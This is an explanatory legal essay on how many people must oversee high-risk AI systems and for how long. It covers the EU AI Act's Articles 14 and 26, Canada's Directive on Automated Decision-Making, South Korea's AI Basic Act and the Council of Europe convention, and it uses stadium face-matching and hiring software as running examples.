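# How Many People Must Oversee a High-Risk AI System, and for How Long

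## What human oversight means and which questions the law must answer

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires it for every system the Act classes as high-risk, and governments outside the EU have written similar rules. These rules rarely state how many people must oversee a system, or for how long.

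Suppose a football club has put cameras over the approach to its stadium, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist of people the club has banned. On the day of a game, the software flags a man walking past gate 4. He may be on the list, or he may be a stranger who looks like someone on it. Linking a person to someone else's record in this way is called a false match. A guard in the control room sees two photographs side by side and has a few seconds to decide whether to send a steward after the man before he disappears into the crowd.

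Nearly everyone in the scene has a legal role, named in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The club, which uses the software under its own authority, is the deployer. The software is a remote biometric identification system because it identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces with a database. (A phone that unlocks for its owner's face performs biometric verification, a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be.) The guard is the overseer, a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system or check its outputs, and who has the power to override or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight does not arise incidentally, and that organisations have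 to designate people for it and train them. A steward who happens to notice that the software has identified the wrong man is therefore not an overseer.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I of the Act, or the safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. AI that controls an insulin pump is a plausible example. The second applies if the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification or sifting job applications. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the term "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the term should exclude AI intended solely for purposes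 such as convenience or performance optimisation. The same reform postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The stadium's software is high-risk because of how it is used, and the club cannot avoid that classification by arguing that the guard is involved. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

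### In the loop, on the loop

Writers on AI distinguish a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision, from a human on the loop, who watches the system run and can intervene, but they have not always used these terms consistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test that in effect separates the two by what happens if the human does nothing. If the stadium's turnstile stays open until the guard presses "confirm", the guard is in the loop and works as what Baum and Laux call a gate. If the software locks the turnstile automatically and the guard can only unlock it, the guard is on the loop and works as a switch.

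A small detail of the interface can determine whether a person must approve an action or can only veto it. If a guard must press a button to approve each stop, nobody gets stopped while the guard is distracted, whereas with a ten-second veto window, the software's decision takes effect. The same person can also have both roles at once. For example, a car might need its driver to confirm every lane change but reroute itself around traffic unless the driver objects.

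Scholars disagree about whether being in the loop makes a person an overseer. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on courts that use AI for decision support, starts from the possibility that courts will give the oversight role to the judges who use the system, since they already review each output and decide whether to defer to it. Baum and Laux accept that one person can do both jobs, but they regard oversight as an on-the-loop role, which requires the person to be prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene. On their account, someone who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Their objection stands even though overseers are easier to count under the wider usage, which includes anyone the deployer assigns to check outputs. Under that usage, the number of overseers can rise without any increase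 in oversight.

### Automation bias

If the software has been right the last sixty times, the guard may only glance at the sixty-first match before sending the steward. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Improving the software may therefore make the guard worse at catching the errors that remain.

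The order in which people see the evidence and the machine's output also affects their judgment. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant will tend to notice the facts that fit the score. As one remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss withholding the machine's output until the person has formed a view of the case.

People also err by trusting algorithms too little. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, discusses both automation bias and "algorithm aversion", the preference for a human's prediction even over that of an algorithm that has proved more accurate. Laux adds that researchers still dispute the evidence on such biases and that nobody can offer a general estimate of how reliable overseers are. So we can't conclude that every overseer simply approves the system's output, or that adding a second overseer solves the problem.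 A second overseer who looks at the same screen and knows what the first one decided can be swayed by both the system and the colleague. This is why there is interest in independent checks, in which each person reaches a conclusion without knowing or being influenced by the other's.

### Three meanings of duration

*'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) divides the duty of human oversight in the Commission's original proposal into what must be overseen, when, and by whom. How long oversight must last is part of "when", and how many people must oversee is part of "by whom". Both questions are ambiguous.

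A question about how long the club oversees its cameras might concern the system's lifecycle, which runs from design through use to withdrawal. Long before match day, an engineer at the provider chose how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. That threshold affects every alert the guard will see, and Laux treats such choices as human influence on the output. Someone could oversee that stage, or a later one when the provider retrains the software. The general oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, concerns the period in which a system is in use. While the Act was still a draft, Laux argued for keeping the scope of oversight open to every major stage, because a system that keeps learning moves back and forth between development and use.

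The question might instead be about coverage, the hours during which at least one overseer is on duty while the system runs. If the cameras run from ten in the morning until midnight and the control room is staffed from noon until ten at night, coverage is ten hours out of fourteen. Whether the gap matters depends on what happens during it. Gaube and colleagues allow for monitoring that is continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event. For Baum and Laux, what matters is whether a person can step in before an output takes effect, however long that takes. The four unstaffed hours harm nobody if matches wait in a queue until a guard comes back. But if the software locks turnstiles by itself, no one can prevent a mistake during those hours, and whoever reads the logs on Monday can only change how the system behaves from then on.

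Watch length is how long one person oversees a system without a break. Ten hours of coverage could be one ten-hour watch or twenty half-hour watches, and a record of coverage alone would not show which. Gaube and colleagues write that people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. They conclude that such oversight is ineffective whatever the person's intentions.

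Like the length of a watch, the time allowed for each case limits what one person can do, but here the danger is having too little time. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer with only a few seconds to react may not learn enough to judge the output, and one with only a split second to overrule it may not manage to press the button. A guard can face both problems on one shift, watching the screen for far too long while having far too little time to check each face.

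### Three meanings of number

The number of checkers per decision is how many people look at the man from gate 4 before the steward moves. The scholarly definitions set only a minimum. Sterz and colleagues write of supervision by "at least one natural person", and Gaube and colleagues of "one or more people". Gaube and colleagues have also drawn up a template for organisations to document their oversight. It has entries for whether an individual or a team does the work and how often monitoring takes place, but it prescribes no figure for either. When they tried the template on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each person can leave the job to the other. This was a design exercise, not an experiment, so it shows that the concern is reasonable but not how often the problem occurs.

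The supervision ratio is a different number, which counts how many systems or vehicles one person oversees at the same time. Here a higher number means less oversight of each one. Baum and Laux give the example of a safety operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots through camera feeds and aggregate figures but does not approve their individual movements.

For the same wages, a club can give each match more time or more reviewers, and it is easy to confuse the two. Suppose the software reports 120 matches an hour, so one guard has at most thirty seconds for each. Hiring a second guard doubles the wage bill. If the guards split the matches, one person checks each face for up to a minute. If both guards check every match, two people check each face, but each still has at most thirty seconds.

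Finally, "number" can refer to layers of review. Laux sorts overseers by whether they can change the initial output. First-degree overseers can change it, like a doctor who weighs an AI system's diagnosis before deciding on treatment, or the guard who decides about the man from gate 4. Second-degree overseers can only correct what has already happened, like an auditor who goes through the club's logs, or an official who hears the complaint of a man whom the stewards wrongly stopped. These categories don't exactly match the loop vocabulary. A guard with a ten-second veto is on the loop because the turnstile locks by default, yet looks like a first-degree overseer because the veto changes the first decision.

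Laux illustrates layering with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its content moderators are first-degree overseers when their judgement determines whether a post stays up. The Oversight Board sits above them and hears appeals. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had taken down. The Board decides cases in panels of five, so the number of layers and the number of people within a layer can vary separately.

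Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. These layers are roles, and one person may fill several. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report and passes the pattern of errors to the developers performs both real-time and systemic oversight.

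A further layer of oversight may not always help. Laux cites experiments by Logg and colleagues in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. An untrained reviewer at the second layer chooses between the machine and another person, with no first judgement of their own to defend, and Laux suspects that such reviewers may be more easily swayed.

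### What one rule leaves open

Under the AI Act's two-person rule, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The rule sets a minimum number of checkers per decision but does not limit their workload or hours. One club could comply with two guards who watch a single gate, spend a full minute on each face and hand over every half hour, while an auditor reads the logs after each game and someone tests the similarity threshold before the season. Another could comply with two guards who clear alerts from forty gates, at ten seconds a face, through a ten-hour shift, with nobody reading the logs or asking where the threshold came from. The second club could also leave the cameras running all night with the control room empty, as long as nobody acted on an identification during those hours. Other parts of the Act might well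 cover the second club's practices, since they require effective oversight and competent guards, but they give a regulator no figures to enforce.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027, so much of the evidence on how many people should oversee a system, and for how long, comes from work older than any AI law. This includes the decades of research on people and automation in aviation and nuclear power that Gaube and colleagues refer to.

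## The EU AI Act's general rule on when and by whom a system is overseen

The AI Act's general rule on human oversight is in two articles. Article 14 governs how providers design a high-risk system, and Article 26 governs how deployers use it. An employer that receives 500 job applications a day and buys software to score them and reject the weakest is a deployer. Neither article specifies how many recruiters must check the software's work.

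### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14(1), in the version on the European Commission's page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". For the employer, that period might last three years, and it includes Sunday nights, when applications come in and the office is empty. Oversight must be possible throughout the period, but the article's phrase does not require anyone to watch the whole time, and it does not limit how long one recruiter may work without a break.

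Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Presumably a well-tested hiring tool therefore needs less oversight than a poorly tested one, but how much less is unclear.

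Article 14(3) comes closest to setting a scale. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A regulator could confidently argue from this that a tool that sends rejection letters by itself needs more oversight than one that ranks candidates for a recruiter to read, but would struggle to justify requiring three recruiters rather than two.

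Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. All of this takes time. The list therefore supports an argument against giving a recruiter ten seconds per application, because nobody can interpret a score correctly without reading some of what the applicant wrote. But the list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no minimum review time.

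Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the only explicit oversight obligation that deployers have. Authority may be of little use to overseers who lack the time to exercise it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers had the power to overrule it, but many were too busy to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

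The Act's general rule does not require more than one overseer, although it refers to overseers in the plural, as "natural persons". Article 14(5) requires at least two people for remote biometric identification, and does so "in addition" to the general rule. That requirement would be unnecessary if the general rule already called for two. One suitable recruiter would therefore satisfy Article 26(2).

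The European Parliament's 2023 amendments, which Laux records, would have required overseers to have the "necessary resources" for effective supervision, though they proposed no figure. That wording would have let an inspector ask whether one recruiter for 500 applications was enough. The final article's "necessary support" is weaker, because a recruiter can have plenty of support and still have far too much to read.

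The vagueness is understandable, because the same two articles cover insulin pumps, exam marking and hiring software, and any single headcount or shift length would make no sense for most of them. Laux thought the draft's loose wording on competence might be the most that was possible in such a broad law while there were no standards for effective oversight.

### Periods that do not measure watching

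The Act does set several time periods, and it is easy to mistake one of them for the duration of oversight. In the version that the EU adopted in 2024, the main ones are these:

| Duty | Who has it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | The system's whole lifecycle |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | The system's lifetime |
| Keeping automatic logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | At least six months, unless other law sets a different period |
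| Keeping technical documentation (Article 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |

In risk management, the provider of the hiring tool works out what might go wrong, for example that the scores penalise career breaks, takes measures against it, and repeats the analysis when new evidence comes in. This can go on for years without anyone looking at a live application. Post-market monitoring is a little closer to watching, since the provider gathers data on how the tool performs for its customers. But a program can gather the data, and the provider is looking for patterns across thousands of applications. The logs can sit on a server for six months without anyone opening them.

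Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation but sets no interval for doing so. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to watch the system. An employer is monitoring a hiring tool whether it checks a dashboard each morning or keeps a recruiter at the screen all day.

### Whether oversight starts before use

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the Commission's first idea of oversight to a 2020 White Paper, in which oversight starts with product design and continues throughout the system's lifecycle. One of the White Paper's examples is a limit, built in by the designer, that makes the system hand the decision to a human under certain conditions. The Commission's 2021 proposal instead tied oversight to the period of use, and the final Article 14(1) does the same.

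Laux argued that oversight should cover every major stage, partly because retraining returns a system to development after it has gone into use. Laux acknowledged that the draft's wording pointed to oversight during use, but noted that Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify oversight measures, and to build in those it can, before the system goes on sale. In Laux's view, developers should take on oversight duties case by case, wherever there would otherwise be a gap.

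The point about Article 14(3) is weaker than it seems, because the article obliges the provider to prepare for oversight, which a company can do without overseeing anything. The point about retraining is harder to dismiss. If the provider retrains the hiring tool every month on recruiters' past decisions, a recruiter oversees the scores that each new version produces. But nobody has a clear duty under Article 14 to oversee the retraining, where the tool may be learning to copy the recruiter's bad habits. The provider's risk management should catch this, but the provider is a company and need not give any one person the job of stopping the retraining.

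Parliament's version of Article 14(1) added that "thorough investigation after an incident" must be possible, from which Laux inferred that oversight might continue after a shutdown. The final Act omits the phrase. Other provisions still cover the duty to investigate incidents, but the omission weakens the case for counting an investigation as Article 14 oversight. It does so only slightly, because drafters also cut words they think are redundant.

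Enqvist found gaps in the 2021 proposal and warned against trusting providers too much to secure the oversight infrastructure. That warning is serious if oversight covers only the period of use, because the provider has already decided what the recruiter can see and which buttons exist before the employer switches the tool on. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a system needs an outside body's assessment before sale only in limited circumstances.

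Spain's agency for the supervision of AI recommends, in a non-binding guide to Article 14, that organisations have procedures to supervise a system from its conception until it is in use (AESIA, 2025).

### Whether anyone has to be there

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system. On this reading, the Act does not require anyone to be present. The verbs support Bauer. Providers must build systems that people "can" oversee and must enable overseers to act, and a provider can do both without knowing whether anyone will oversee the system.

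This reading fits the Act as a whole less well. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to someone. That person must be able to override the system in time, which a stop button in an office locked overnight doesn't allow. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* finds an implicit requirement in Article 14 that the designated person can understand the information and act on it. AESIA more directly calls for a human to be present at some point in the process.

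Bauer also relies on the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. In Bauer's account, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn the output. The guidelines are poor support because they concern which systems are high-risk, and according to the sentence that Data Protection Report quotes from them, human involvement does not affect the classification.

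The Act seems to require a person who can step in before the harm becomes hard to undo, and how often that person must be present depends on the system. As with the stadium's unstaffed hours, an empty office does no harm while a hiring system's rejections wait in a queue. If the letters go out at midnight on Saturday, a recruiter can still reverse the decisions on Monday, with little harm to the applicant unless the job has been filled. A wrong dose of insulin needs a faster response, because it could seriously harm the patient before Monday.

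Bauer is more persuasive on enforcement. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but can't tell from the output whether that person would catch a mistake. In a study that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

EU data protection law has dealt with this problem for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a machine alone. Because the right covers only "solely" automated decisions, a company has an incentive to add a person who approves everything. Laux quotes a warning from Europe's data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the AI Act, an employer that adds a recruiter to review decisions must still follow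 the rules, because they require that review. Neither law sets a minimum number of reviewers or a minimum review time.

### Whether deployers must do what the provider specifies

Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but not requiring deployers to take them. If they are right, this is a large gap. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but doubt that this general duty clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as requiring only passive observation, plus suspending the system if a risk appears.

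The problem with this reading is that Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures, so an employer that ignores those measures is not following the instructions. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for the purpose of implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, which makes little sense if the deployer may skip them. VDE, a German engineering association, lists implementing the measures among the deployer's tasks under that paragraph, and AESIA's guide says the deployer "must implement them". Laux understood the draft similarly, as a shared responsibility in which the provider makes oversight possible and the deployer carries it out.

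The reading by Gardhouse and colleagues therefore looks wrong as a general statement, though it is closer to the truth when the instructions are vague. If the hiring tool's manual requires only "appropriate human oversight", the employer can comply with almost any arrangement. The employer has something definite to do when the manual requires a trained recruiter to read every application that scores below 40 before the company rejects it.

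The manual could therefore make a number legally binding. If a provider wrote that no reviewer should handle more than 60 applications an hour, the employer would have to respect that limit. It is less clear that a manual could require the employer to have five reviewers, because headcount and rosters look very much like the "resources and activities" that Article 26(3) leaves to the deployer. Providers also have a commercial reason to leave such figures out, since software that needs more reviewers is harder to sell.

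### The postponement and the missing standards

Neither article applies to the employer yet. European Union Regulation 2026/1744, of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as fields where the December 2027 date applies.

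Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before those rules took effect only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years if the tool never gets a major redesign.

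The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Regulators presume that a provider meets the Act's requirements if its system conforms to a harmonised standard, so one would expect the standards to contain any figures for oversight. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

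The draft standard on human oversight has changed number. AESIA's guide of December 2025 refers to a draft, prEN 18229-1, that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The version released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute DIN published on 7 August 2026 and opened to public comment until 7 October.

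Judging by its clause headings, DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) seems to address time and workload. It has clauses on "reaction timeframe", on "overload and conflict", on reviewing who has which oversight task, and on cases where a human can't technically intervene in real time. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the fact. No heading mentions how many overseers a system needs or how long a shift may last. The draft is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so any figure in it would probably reach the employer through the provider's instructions.

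Under a temporary rule in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on a standard if the comment stage goes well, and then deal with the comments in the next version. A limit on shifts requested in comments on the draft this autumn might therefore not appear until a second edition.

The Commission's guidance has not yet filled the gap. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission plans to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements and guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers during 2026.

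### What the existing guidance adds

The Act leaves the choice open, but AESIA's guide usually recommends that high-risk uses have a human in the loop who validates each action, even when there are a great many of them. It cautions against letting the system act first and having a person correct it afterwards, because the damage to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. In its example of software that proposes amounts of public aid, an official reviews the families' applications one by one.

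That recommendation greatly affects staffing, because the system can then decide only as many cases a day as people can review. AESIA's guide lists 32 pieces of documentation for providers and deployers, including one that explains the chosen level of autonomy, but none on the number of reviewers or their time per case.

The EDPS paper covers working conditions in more detail, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It defines oversight as the active involvement of "at least one human operator" and recommends healthy working hours and sufficient time for review. The time needed depends on the judgement involved. A reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law.

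EDPS discusses checking a sample of decisions when volumes are high. It acknowledges that the review usually comes after the decision has taken effect, and that errors in decisions about people outside the sample may never be noticed. It also discusses adding a second reviewer, who can either review the first one's decision or make an independent check at the same time.

The paper also discusses Laux's proposal that overseers such as auditors should serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they check. Articles 14 and 26 also set no limit on how many months or years an overseer may serve.

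Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) make the most direct suggestion of a time limit in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. They compare two ways to test whether a company complies. In one, an auditor works through a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had training. They say the checklist could include "specific maximum durations for human oversight tasks", but they mention this only as one of an endless number of possible items and propose no figure.

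The alternative to a checklist is to test whether the oversight works. Overseers monitor a system for a set time, and researchers record whether they notice and correct faulty outputs. This measures what the Act is meant to achieve, but it takes money and people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. A checklist is cheaper, but a company can pass it with an overseer who catches nothing. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always explain afterwards why its choice was the best available.

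### Five hundred applications a day

Suppose the rules already apply to the employer, and the tool's instructions require trained staff to review its output and reverse it where necessary. The employer first has to decide which applications a person will read. If it followed AESIA's advice, a person would read all 500. If it takes a random sample of 50 instead, there is a nine in ten chance that no person will read the application of someone the tool wrongly rejects.

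The company also has to decide how long a recruiter should spend reading each application. At three minutes each, 500 applications take 25 hours, an hour more than four recruiters can cover in a day if each has six hours to spare. At thirty seconds each, they take a little over four hours, so one recruiter could read them all in a day. A company that chose either time could show that it had assigned oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to overrule the tool. An inspector might argue that thirty seconds is too short for anyone to interpret the output correctly, but could not cite a required minimum.

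The company must decide whether the single recruiter needs breaks during the four hours, a question on which there is better evidence from airport security than from personnel departments. The company must also decide whether rejections wait over the weekend, and whether the same recruiter should still be doing this job in two years.

A second reader for each application would double the review hours and might not help with the errors that matter most. The EDPS paper reports experiments by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. The researchers found that participants did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and that employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Two recruiters at the same company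 may well make the same mistake. Langer and colleagues suggest that overseers in hiring may need training in ethical reasoning, whereas the overseer of a driverless car has to stay alert for long periods.

The employer could collect its own figures. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which a test copy of the system makes deliberate mistakes to see who notices them. The employer could mix twenty wrongly rejected applications into a day's batch and count how many the recruiter catches at thirty seconds each and at three minutes each, and in the first hour and the fourth. The results would give it evidence for its roster that an inspector could examine. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require such a test, and a small firm may have nobody who knows how to run one.

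## How Canada, South Korea and the Council of Europe set oversight

The EU's general rule lets the organisations that make and use AI systems decide how many people oversee a system and for how long. Three other texts deal with the same questions. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making governs federal departments, South Korea's AI Basic Act governs businesses, and a Council of Europe convention will govern the states that ratify it. Only the Canadian directive ever requires more than one person, and that requirement applies to the experts who examine a system before launch, not to the officials who decide people's cases.

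### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It would cover, for example, software that a federal department used to help decide who gets a disability benefit, even if an officer signed every decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classes a system as partial automation if it gives an officer an assessment that influences the decision, and partial automation is within scope.

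The department has to complete a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the project's percentage score determines its impact level. A score of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), up to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). The questions include how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible.

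The important boundary for human oversight is between Levels II and III. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets a system at Level I or II decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and people must be able to intervene at specific points before it. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept this boundary and proposed that people at the upper levels review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's questionnaire guidance of October 2025 still describes human involvement as increasing with the level.

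"A human" means one person, and neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft sets a minimum time for that person to spend. If the benefit software is at Level III and one officer must decide 300 files in a seven-hour day, the officer has 84 seconds for each. The department has arguably complied, but it is doubtful that anyone can check a medical history for accuracy in that time.

Mitigation can also move a project to a lower level. A department earns up to 75 further points for measures such as consulting people, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. If it earns at least 80 per cent of those points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. Suppose the benefit software scores 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55 per cent, which is Level III. With good mitigation the score falls to about 79 points, or 47 per cent, which is Level II, and the software may reject applicants by itself.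 These measures may well make the software safer, but wide consultation does not help a person who wrongly loses the benefit.

Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On the risk questions, not knowing an answer can therefore lower the level.

### Peer review before launch

Outside experts check that self-assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they should first confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They then examine things such as data quality, fairness, security and the model itself, and the department publishes their report or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. The guide suggests allowing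 one to three months.

Level I requires no expert reviewers, Levels II and III require at least one, and Level IV requires at least two, who must produce at least two independent reports. These figures are in the guide, which the government has apparently updated to match the 2025 amendment, and they are unchanged from the 2023 directive. The 2023 directive also let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, but the 2024 draft removed that option.

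These reviewers do not check individual decisions. An expert might spend two months on the benefit software and find that it treats applicants with rare conditions badly, but that expert won't help decide whether a particular applicant gets the money. A Level IV system therefore needs two experts before launch and one human for each final decision afterward.

Even before launch, each part of the system may get only one expert check from the two reviewers. The guide asks for both technical and ethical expertise, so a statistician might write one report and an ethicist the other. The guide is stricter about the reviewers' independence from the project. It advises departments to choose outside reviewers and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's work, since each might go easy on the other.

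One weakness of this arrangement is that a project wrongly scored as Level I, the lowest level, gets no peer reviewer, so no outsider has to check for the mistake.

Once a system launches, the directive requires departments to monitor its outcomes "on a scheduled basis" and to update its impact assessment on a schedule, but it sets no interval for either. The assessment guidance suggests more frequent updates where volumes are high or the system is at Level III or IV. A department could plausibly choose an interval of six months or two years.

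The directive also has less legal force than a statute. Mabkhout, whose article uses it as the main example, notes that government directives are not truly legally binding. A department that ignores this one faces measures under the Financial Administration Act, but it is less clear that a rejected applicant could enforce it.

### South Korea's duty of human supervision

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Enforcement Decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's strictest duties concern "high-impact AI", roughly the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk class. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists areas that include student assessment in schools and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies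 for a service. Software that decides disability benefits would probably be covered in Korea as well.

Article 34 places duties on businesses that provide high-impact AI or build it into their products or services, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim. One item in the list of duties is "Human management and supervision of High-impact AI", as translated in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. That item does not specify how many people must supervise, or for how long.

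The decree adds procedural duties. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a business must define when and how people can intervene, have ways to interrupt the system and undo what it did, schedule inspections and maintenance, and train staff. It must also name a responsible manager and give contact details. Baker Botts' description of these duties includes no headcount, no limit on cases per supervisor and no maximum shift. The closest requirements are the named manager, who answers for the supervision but need not do any of it, and the inspection schedule, which the business sets itself.

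Baker Botts also mentions real-time monitoring for unsafe behaviour. Software can do this without a person watching, as it can with the EU's post-market monitoring.

The Korean government is evidently willing to put figures in its rules. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the ministry set the threshold for "high-performance AI", a separate class with its own safety duties, at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) during training. That figure only determines which systems belong to the class, and a required number of supervisors for every high-impact system would be much harder to get right.

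South Korea could still set a number without a new statute, because Article 34 also obliges businesses to carry out additional tasks that the National AI Committee determines. Guidelines could also include a number, though it would presumably not be binding. The National Information Society Agency published practical guidelines for businesses on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

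### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems. Under Article 8, each party must have adequate transparency and oversight requirements for those activities, suited to the context and risks. For the benefit software, those activities would include choosing the training data, testing the system, making decisions with it and withdrawing it.

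This covers a longer period than the EU's general rule on human oversight, which applies while the system is in use, but the duty is much looser. The convention does not require the overseer to be a person who watches the system or reviews its decisions. A state could plausibly comply by having an authority audit benefits software once a year, or by requiring an official to approve every rejection.

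The parties must write the detailed rules and decide whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or address the risks through other appropriate measures. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that Norway chose to apply the principles directly and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declares that it will apply the principles to private actors through the AI Act, and adds that other EU law may contribute. The treaty's lifecycle duty therefore reaches companies in the EU through the AI Act, whose own rule on human oversight is narrower.

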